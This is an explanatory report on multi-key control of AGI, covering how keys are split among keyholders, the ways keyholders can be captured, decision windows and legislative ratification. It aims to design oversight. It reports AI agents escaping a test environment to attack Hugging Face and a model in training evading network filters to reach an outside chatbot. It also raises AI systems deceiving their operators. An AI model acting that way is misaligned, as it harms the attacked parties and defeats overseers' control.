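# Democratic checks on multi-key control of AGI

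## What multi-key control of AGI is and why it could leave power with a few

Multi-key control is a legal or cryptographic rule that requires several separate people or bodies to agree before a project takes a major step, such as training a larger model, deploying it, or decrypting its weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). Researchers have proposed versions of it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model, so the weights are the obvious thing to protect this way.

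A president or chief executive who wants to do something unlawful has so far needed other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If one leader commands an AGI that can do those people's work, there may be nobody left to refuse. Harris and Harris (2025), in the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project*, warn that one person at a computer console might launch cyberattacks able to cripple a nation, without anyone else approving or even knowing. Multi-key control addresses this by bringing back a few people who could refuse. The oligarchy objection is that it only moves power from one person to a small group. If nine people command the project together, those nine may become the new rulers.

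### Thresholds, blocking groups and split keys

A keyholder is a person or body whose agreement counts toward approving a step. If a step needs the agreement of k of the n keyholders, k is the threshold. The blocking group is the smallest number of keyholders who can stop the step by refusing, which is n − k + 1. With nine keyholders and a threshold of six, any four can block a step, because only five are left to agree.

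The threshold and the blocking group always add up to n + 1, which is ten in this case. Whoever raises the threshold to make a seizure of power harder therefore also makes obstruction easier, one keyholder at a time. Some made-up numbers show how steep the exchange is. Suppose that an outside party has a one-in-five chance of winning over any given keyholder, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. With nine keyholders the odds are these:

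| Threshold | Blocking group | Chance that captured keyholders can force a step | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00005% | 87% |

A single leader would give 20% in both of the right-hand columns. Compared with that, requiring six of nine keyholders cuts the chance of a forced step about 65-fold and more than halves the chance of a blocked one. Requiring unanimity lets any one captured keyholder block every step, though it looks safest against seizure. A captured group does little harm by blocking the release of dangerous weights, but could do a great deal by blocking a shutdown.

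Nearly all of this protection depends on the assumption that the keyholders are independent, and most problems with multi-key control arise when they are not. If a single event can win over all nine keyholders, because one person appointed them all or because they all read the same false briefing, the chance of capture goes back to one in five, however many keys there are.

If a k-of-n rule exists only on paper, whoever runs the computers can ignore it. Cryptography makes the rule harder to ignore. The project encrypts the weights, so that nobody can use them without a decryption key (a very long secret number), and then splits the key among the keyholders. The standard way to split it is secret sharing, which avoids two problems with cutting the number into nine strips. All nine holders would have to turn up, and each strip would reveal part of the key. The best-known version, which the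 cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact from school geometry that two points fix a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The keyholders receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One keyholder has only one point, and a line can be drawn through it from any possible key. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so seeing one share leaves every key exactly as likely as before.) To require six of nine keyholders, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients. It takes six points to determine this curve, so any of the 84 possible groups of six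 can rebuild the key, while five keyholders who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

The method is vulnerable both when the key is split and when it is reassembled. In the simple version, a dealer knows the key at the start and has to destroy it. When six keyholders later combine their shares, the whole key exists in one place again. This raises the separate problem of what a key still controls once somebody has unlocked the weights.

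### Published designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a very concrete design. The research organisation Forethought published the note as work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The note uses a stricter definition of AGI: a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built up a shared system of communications satellites. Nine states would found it: the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

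Votes would be proportional to equity. The US would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that have agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone, which amounts to single-key control of everyday business. Forethought makes this concession for the sake of speed and American consent.

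Major decisions follow different voting rules. They include deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting the main constraints in the model specification, the written account of how a model should behave and whom it should obey. The proposal's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine. The draft treaty at the end requires only two-thirds of the votes.

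Under either wording the US can block any major decision, because everybody else together holds at most 48% and the bar is about 67%. The US and its eight co-founders hold 67% of the equity, a third of a percentage point above the bar, so if one founder with an average share drops out, the rest need votes from elsewhere to pass a decision. But equity held by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the count left their shares out, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. This assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes; if it didn't, the US share would be even larger. Only the requirement for six founders, which the treaty text omits, would then stop the US from acting alone, so whether the design is multi-key control at all could depend on that missing clause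 and on how votes are counted.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding state one part, "if technically feasible", regardless of its equity, so that any six of the nine could unlock them. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave the US out. So although the US can veto every major decision, six of its allies could decrypt the weights against its will. If they then deployed the model, they would break the treaty, but the lock would not stop them. Forethought wants the lock because it fears the US might seize the project's data centres after AGI exists. It would also give the leaders of all nine founding states access to kill switches in those data centres, half of which would be in the US.

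Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from a purely American project under government control. Her keyholders are the members of a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board binding authority over the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The board could make reversible decisions by simple majority, but would need a supermajority to make irreversible ones or to let the project pass through a series of checkpoints. For how to appoint members, she points to two American nuclear bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The latter has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from any one party.

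Hastings-Woodhouse's board has a vote but no cryptographic lock, so its power depends on the executive branch obeying the statute. She would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AGI to the wider policy establishment, partly to limit the board's own power. The board would therefore have no formal say if a president wanted to turn a technically safe AGI on domestic opponents. She treats concentration of power as a serious matter outside the scope of her paper.

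Harris and Harris mostly raise questions, which they drew up after talking to nuclear deterrence specialists as part of an investigation with more than 100 interviews. They write about superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. They ask how many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision, which decisions count as major, and which codes and keys the project should use. Operators of nuclear weapons have roughly two choices, where to aim and whether to launch, but a user can ask an AI system for almost anything, so the project would need some way to validate the instructions themselves. They also ask how a project could remove participants who seem compromised, and how to keep the removal mechanism from being compromised too. They give no number for n or k. Contrary to a common picture of nuclear control, they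 point out that commanders well below the president hold delegated authority to launch in some circumstances, and they expect an AGI project to need similar delegation for narrow, urgent decisions.

### Who decides today

No government has implemented any of these designs. As of early December 2026, the American companies that train frontier models still decide for themselves when to train and release them, and federal oversight rests mainly on promises. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. On 29 September he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for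 AI).

The signatories agreed to build four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board to receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, although IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage that leaves room for later laws. An auditor can report a fault and a committee can press for a repair, but neither holds a key in the sense used here, because none of the four layers makes a company wait for an outsider's consent before it trains or releases a model.

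The accord remains voluntary, but the parties have since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

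In October Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report to him. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will soon take control of Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, and that party leaders have not even decided whether to create a special committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework. Such a law would bind the companies more tightly than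 the accord does, but it would not by itself create keyholders.

### The oligarchy objection

There is a reasonable case that a group is safer than a single ruler even if nobody supervises the group. Forethought gives two reasons for expecting a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one democracy. First, each member fears that the others will disempower it, so each will demand checks on the coalition. Second, few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so a decision that needs the typical leader's assent is much less likely to go wrong than one that depends on a single leader, who may be the exception. The second reason follows the same logic as the table above, and it also holds only if the members' loyalties are separate.

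However, no higher authority constrains the nine-state group. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that a government can take over a company that is becoming extremely powerful, but that no similar constraint binds a project led by a government. Other countries could threaten war or an embargo on chip-making components, but a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain would have less to fear from them. Including the whole supply chain therefore strengthens the project but leaves fewer outsiders able to restrain it. Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one nation.

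Designers also cannot simply enlarge the group until it resembles the public. Harris and Harris argue that the controlling group has to stay small to keep secrets, and that checks and balances take time which a project in a race may not have. They add that a ruler whose revenue comes from an automated economy no longer needs the population as workers or taxpayers, so the population loses much of its power to resist. Six keyholders in that position would depend on almost nobody but one another.

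The objection is right that these designs leave final power with a few people, but it overstates the case when it treats nine rulers as no better than one, because one of the nine cannot seize power alone. Multi-key control does not protect against the capture of six of the nine, and the value of any democratic addition depends on how those six are captured.

### Four routes to capture

Keyholder capture means that keyholders come to serve an outside party, their appointer or themselves instead of the public. This can happen through bribery, threats, packing, collusion, or manipulation of what keyholders know. A remedy for one of these may not work against the others.

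An outsider such as a foreign intelligence service, a company or a faction may bribe or threaten the keyholders one by one. In the nine-member group, it must win over six members to force a step and four to block one. The assumption of independence is most plausible here, because each further approach costs money and risks exposure. Multi-key control therefore protects best against this route, though not completely. Harris and Harris want regular tests of the keyholders for signs of duress or foreign influence. They would also test the communication channels, because an attacker could use a forged approval just as well as a bought one.

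An appointer can legally pack the group by filling its seats with people who already agree. Filling six of nine seats in effect returns control to a single leader, and filling four secures a veto. The party limit on the nuclear safety board is one safeguard, but its effect depends on the voting rule. If the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes had five members and required a two-thirds supermajority, four would have to agree, so a party with three seats could not approve an irreversible step alone, though it could still win every ordinary vote. Forethought's design is harder to pack because nine governments would each choose their own representative, but a dominant ally can pressure governments in ways that no appointment rule would prevent.

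Collusion involves no outsider. Six keyholders agree to use the AGI for their own benefit and cut out the other three. The oligarchy objection is mainly about this case. Mutual suspicion restrains collusion somewhat, since each conspirator has to trust five others not to expose the plan or turn on him later. But such trust grows among people who meet often in private over a long time, and the secrecy that protects an AGI project from spies would also give its keyholders privacy to conspire.

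Even honest keyholders can be manipulated, because they rely on briefings that other people write, and whoever controls the briefings may control the vote. Harris and Harris report complaints from dozens of people in government and AI companies that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Harris and Harris recommend that overseers talk directly and constantly to the technical researchers. The AI itself may also deceive keyholders. Harris and Harris expect that systems on the way to superintelligence may learn to persuade or compel their operators, and they suggest that no team member should query a sufficiently persuasive system alone. For the same reason, Hastings-Woodhouse would prevent any interaction between the model and the staff member on duty to carry out an emergency pause. Adding keyholders does little to solve this problem, because the same false report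 can reach all of them. Another keyholder helps only if that person has some other way of finding out the truth.

### Five democratic additions

Five additions could give the public or its representatives some power over the keyholders. With ratification, a keyholder decision would lapse or never take effect unless a legislature approved it. Publication would let everyone see how each keyholder voted. Term limits and rotation would replace keyholders on a fixed schedule, regardless of their conduct. Recall would allow a keyholder to be removed before their term ends. Sortition would choose keyholders by lot, usually with some balancing so that they match the population.

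No known plan for AGI combines the five checks, and the proposals above mostly come close to one without including it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create the board but does not ask it to ratify the board's decisions. She proposes rotation for the staff member who carries out pauses, but not for the board. Harris and Harris urge the United States to commit publicly to as much transparency and oversight as it can, but they do not propose a published record of votes. They come closest to recall when they raise the question of removing compromised participants, but they leave the mechanism open.

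Sortition, or choosing citizens by lot, has the clearest advocates among people who write about AI. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for citizens' assemblies selected this way, with expert briefing, skilled facilitation and authority to set binding goals and constraints for AI. These assemblies would have power over what AI is for, but would not hold a key. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a weaker version, a hypothetical assembly of 100 British citizens who deliberate for 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. The government commits only to respond publicly to their key recommendations.

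## Which decisions the keyholders would take and how much time each allows

A check that takes two months cannot stop a cyberattack that lasts two days, but it may be fast enough to approve the release of a model. Whether any of the five additions is too slow depends on the decision window, which is the time between learning that a decision is needed and the point when it no longer matters.

Keyholders deciding whether to stop something must act before the harm is done. Disconnecting the servers achieves little once an intruder has copied the weights. When they are deciding whether to go ahead with something, they can usually wait without causing irreversible damage, until the delay becomes too great a disadvantage, for instance because a rival has released something similar. A project also knows well in advance that it will want to train or release a model, so it can put the question to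 its keyholders early, which it can't do in an emergency.

### Halting a run or containing an incident

Harris and Harris want a project to be able to halt development if there is evidence of a serious security breach, technical evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or signs that oversight may fail. Of the three, a breach probably leaves the least time to decide.

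In the emergency pause that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment. One designated colleague would carry out the instruction. Within an hour, the person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in a report to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat looked credible, the matter would reach the board and a senior official of the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If nobody at a lower level had resolved the concern, the board would decide whether to resume training.

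The president could also order an immediate halt, but only through the same designated colleague. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote switch. Every halt would depend on one person being reachable and willing, which is the kind of reliance the system is meant to avoid. Having a deputy on duty would reduce this weakness.

She also considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause, since a saboteur might abuse the power to order one. She replies that a pause of more than an hour would need senior approval, so a malicious one would do little harm. A delay in answering a request could do far more harm if the danger is real.

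The board therefore takes no part in the first halt. Harris and Harris also expect some delegation, but would send other decisions up to someone with greater democratic accountability. The urgent decisions they would delegate include those of cyber operators, who may need to act quickly and leave few traces for foreign intelligence services to find. Delegating the halt is much safer, though the two may be equally urgent, because a mistaken halt wastes some training time while a mistaken cyberattack could start a conflict.

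An incident in July 2026 illustrates how the time to act can run out before anyone knows that a decision is needed. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems when the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the core of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

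OpenAI thus needed 12 days from the start of the main attack to learn that it had a decision to make. By the time its staff contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, Hugging Face had already stopped it on its own systems, according to OpenAI's 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026). No voting rule for keyholders at OpenAI would have helped, because nobody there knew to call a vote. Even if OpenAI had detected the attack promptly, keyholders would have had little time to decide. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the agents' messages, found that hundreds of agents were using one agent's method of extracting files within hours of that agent discovering it.

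OpenAI could still contain the risk of another attack. It deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had led the attack, and it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes that pause and also discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) for OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The public learned of the second pause 29 days after OpenAI had traced the attack.

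The company then aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

In a newer case, on 20 September, an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the network filters and consulted an outside chatbot without authorisation. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after that. An automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, the stop came about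 two hours late.

Detection had improved from days to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came after a person started looking. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This removes the mechanical delay, but someone still has to give the order. Nine keyholders in several time zones would struggle to give it within half an hour. They can decide beforehand who may halt a run and what signs would justify it, and review afterwards whether that person acted properly.

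Government systems may be able to carry news of an emergency quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Legal reporting deadlines are much longer. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The bill, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. A report made within that deadline could inform a decision to resume work, but in September it could have arrived almost three days after the run had stopped.

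### Resuming, starting a larger run or widening permissions

Restarting is a slower matter, and Hastings-Woodhouse counts it among the decisions that should need a supermajority. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. She would require the same at four checkpoints in the life of each model:

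- before pre-training, the main and most expensive stage of training;
- after pre-training, before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour and improves its skills;
- before the project's own staff use the model, whether for research or anything else;
- before the model gains access to additional systems, data or computing power.

The project can anticipate the first three decisions because it plans its training runs. Requests for extra permissions are likely to be smaller and more frequent, and a board that had to vote on each one might soon approve them out of habit. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve internal use for some purposes and not for others. A board could extend this by approving a defined set of permissions in advance and voting only on requests outside it.

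In 2026, companies took between 11 days and several weeks to restart work. OpenAI's stoppage after the July attack included its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models until 1 October. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

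These stoppages left time for substantial work. OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that had kept limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company patched the software and resumed training without internet access, then announced the resumption three weeks later, on 23 October. The company itself judged the new protections sufficient. A body of keyholders could have met several times before 1 October to question that judgement.

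OpenAI's internal procedure has since moved closer to the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before outsiders got access. The timetable resembles that of multi-key control, but company committees oversee the reviews and no outside keyholder has to agree.

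More time to deliberate will not always produce an answer. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing in 2025, accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than that year's. If her board held to its standard, the project might have to stop at a checkpoint until researchers could write one.

### Deploying a model or releasing its weights

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the time available for a decision depends on when the count starts. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can receive this rating, the highest risk level in the company's safety rules, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI formally gave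 Astra the rating on 1 September. That day it declined to say when the model would be broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began the release, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, four weeks after its first conclusion and two days after the formal rating.

Keyholders would have had 28 days if they were summoned at the first warning, but only two if they were summoned at the formal rating, and they would not have known the time was so short. The rating was also a poor starting point because OpenAI had already decided by then that its safeguards were good enough for release. A rule that gives keyholders a say over release therefore has to start their review period at the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability, before the developer has made that decision.

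A release is also easier to postpone than a shutdown. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release during August, and in November it said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. It could also release in stages, and at first gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. Keyholders who approved such a limited release could still withdraw access later.

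They could not do the same with published weights. The developer can switch off a service it runs, but copies of the weights stay with whoever has downloaded them. The decision to publish should therefore get at least the full several weeks, and taking longer would not weaken the safety case. The pressure to hurry comes from competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause had made it lose ground while it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

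### Changing the model specification or the project's rules

Keyholders can take months to decide on amendments to the model specification and to the project's own rules, including the rules on who holds the keys. Even if a deployed model behaves badly, the project can withdraw it at once and rewrite the specification later. Keyholders should be suspicious of an urgent proposal to change whom the model obeys, since a group trying to seize power would want that change.

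OpenAI's revision of its safety procedures gives a rough idea of how long such changes take. The company announced the planned revision in August, published early guidelines in late September and described the new stages and reviews in November. It tightened some security requirements within weeks. A project could likewise let temporary restrictions take effect quickly while keyholders take longer over permanent rules.

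Keyholders can also prepare for fast decisions by setting rules in advance. Fist and colleagues recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, draw up "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a specified level of capability or risk triggers an agreed response. Keyholders could spend months agreeing on such a rule, so that an official would later only have to determine whether a model had reached the specified level.

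That requires a threshold that outsiders can check. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set threshold. They suggested basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Keyholders who relied on perplexity might learn too late that a model had crossed the threshold.

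### What could change during a 60-day review

Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would grow by 22% in software development and 32% in cybersecurity during a 60-day review (a doubling time of *d* months gives growth by a factor of 2^(2/*d*) in two months). If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by 41%, so a system that could handle ten-hour tasks at the start of the review would have a successor that could handle 14-hour tasks by the end. Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length, and a small gain may matter a great deal if it takes a model past a threshold.

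The model under review does not improve unless the project keeps working on it. Models at rival laboratories do improve in the meantime, as do the project's other models if it keeps training them. Keyholders who take 60 days may therefore make a sound decision about a model that is no longer the project's most capable.

All these figures assume that the pace stays the same, but it may not if AI systems take over AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this could accelerate development dramatically, because automated researchers can copy themselves and come to outnumber their overseers. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but are less sure how much automation would speed up capability gains.

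How much AI speeds up research depends mainly on how much of the process stays slow. If coding takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% of its former time, a speedup of only 1.8 times. If AI also designs and interprets the experiments, the speedup could be much higher, though each experiment would still need computing time. The table shows by what factor capability would grow in 60 days under different assumptions.

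| Doubling time at today's pace | No speed-up | Research three times as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 months | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 32 |

The right-hand column is a simple extrapolation, and real progress might hit limits long before a 32-fold gain. But the number of decisions would also rise with the pace of research. Suppose every doubling requires a 60-day review. With a four-month doubling time, the keyholders would be reviewing half the time. If research ran ten times as fast, five doublings would occur during a single review.

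### Whether the windows will shrink to hours

People who expect keyholders to have very little time worry about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself until it is radically superhuman within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and adds that a point of no return could come earlier, with very little notice. In such a case, keyholders could influence the outcome only through decisions they had already made.

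Others think developers can and should make time. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. The plan depends on an agreement between the major powers, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, concedes that its audience will probably not listen. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on how much a project lets AI accelerate its research, which a single project could adopt alone. She reasons that if research ran 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

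The pessimists are already right about halts and containment, since the July attack spread within hours and the September run required a decision within minutes. The other decisions have so far been easy to schedule. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important training for weeks, and Anthropic also delayed pre-training of new models by six weeks for reasons it said were unrelated to any incident. The companies chose these delays and could end them at will, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do if it feared losing a race to China. They show that a leading developer can wait for weeks and remain in business.

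The time given below for each decision is an estimate based on a handful of cases at private companies. The estimates assume that research does not speed up severalfold and that the project waits while its keyholders deliberate.

| Decision class | Decision window | What should start the clock | Cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run or containing an incident | Minutes to days | An automatic alert or a warning from staff | OpenAI took 12 days to discover the July attack, but under three hours to stop the September run after flagging it |
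| Resuming after a halt, starting a larger run or widening permissions | Days to weeks | A completed safety case or a planned checkpoint | OpenAI resumed after 11 days in October; Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks |
| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | Weeks | The first credible evidence of a dangerous capability | OpenAI released Astra 28 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating |
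| Changing the model specification or the project's rules | Months | A written proposal | OpenAI took three months from announcing a revision of its safety framework to describing its new stages and reviews |

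## Ratification of key decisions by a legislature

Ratification would mean that a handful of keyholders need approval from a legislature of several hundred elected members for key decisions. Nobody has tried this with decisions about AGI, so the evidence comes from analogies with war, arms exports and nuclear weapons, where legislatures have long had a formal say over executives that can act quickly and in secret.

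### Four ways to involve a legislature

The strictest form of ratification is prior approval, under which keyholders may not act until the legislature votes yes. Under a lapse rule, they may act at once but must stop if the legislature has not approved by a deadline. Under a disapproval rule, the decision takes effect, often after a short waiting period, unless the legislature votes against it. The weakest form is notice, under which keyholders inform a small committee of legislators with security clearance, who cannot veto the decision.

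| Form | Who must act | If nobody acts | Time in the closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Supporters of the step must win a vote | The step does not happen | Three days for an urgent German troop deployment |
| Lapse rule | Supporters must win a vote before the deadline | The step must stop | 60 days for American military operations, or 90 with an extension |
| Disapproval | Opponents must win a vote | The step goes ahead | 15 or 30 days for American arms sales |
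| Notice | The executive must inform the committee | The step goes ahead | Before a covert operation starts or, exceptionally, some time afterwards |

The forms differ most when the legislature does nothing. Inaction blocks a step that needs prior approval but allows one that stands unless disapproved. In the United States, the forms also differ in how many votes it takes to stop a president. A majority of either chamber can withhold approval, so 51 senators are enough to stop a step that needs it. If the president vetoes a disapproval, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. A step that stands unless disapproved could therefore survive the opposition of 66 senators and the entire House.

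### INS v. Chadha and the legislative veto

The US Congress could once block executive decisions much more easily. Many statutes let one or both chambers cancel a decision without sending anything to the president, a device called the legislative veto. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives had cancelled the suspension by its own resolution.

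The Court ruled against the House by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had legislated by altering a person's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would strike down nearly 200 other statutory provisions. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a judgment against a legislative veto that required both chambers to agree.

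Under *Chadha*, Congress can't let the House cancel a keyholder decision by objecting within 30 days. It can still require a new law approving the decision before it takes effect, because that law would go to the president like any other.

Legislative vetoes have survived informally. By 2005 Congress had enacted more than 400 new ones, most of which require an agency to get a committee's consent before taking actions such as moving money between programmes. Agencies usually comply because the same committees write their budgets. An AGI project funded by annual appropriations would have the same reason to comply, but could lose it once the project earned its own revenue.

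### The 60-day clock of the War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to regain some control over military action after Vietnam. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), a president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours. He must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation, extends the deadline by law or cannot meet because of an armed attack. He may take another 30 days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The 60-day limit applies even if he fails to notify Congress.

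The resolution also sets a timetable so that Congress doesn't miss the deadline through ordinary delay. If a member introduces an authorising bill by day 30, the first chamber's committee must report it by day 36 and the second chamber's by day 46. Each chamber must hold a floor vote within three days of its committee's report, and negotiators must settle any differences between the chambers by day 56.

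Congress originally had a second tool. It could order withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. The timetable for passing one allows up to 36 days, plus several more if the chambers pass different versions. After *Chadha* cast doubt on this tool, Congress added a fast procedure for a joint resolution, which the president can veto. President Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 and another on Iran in 2020.

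*War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman 2020) examines all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports that presidents had sent by the end of 2019. In 97 of them, the president claimed to act on his constitutional authority alone. In six, he also relied on a statute, and these included reports on the start of some major wars. Presidents have mostly obeyed the duty to report, but they have been more careful about triggering the resolution's deadline. Bridgeman classes 38 of the reports as involving actual or imminent hostilities, but from 1975 to September 2012 only one report cited the provision that triggers the deadline, and the operation it covered was already over.

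Presidents have continued operations past day 60 and offered legal arguments for doing so. President Clinton's air war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days without specific authorisation, and his lawyers argued that Congress had approved the war by funding it. In 2011, President Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" because American forces faced little danger and none were on the ground.

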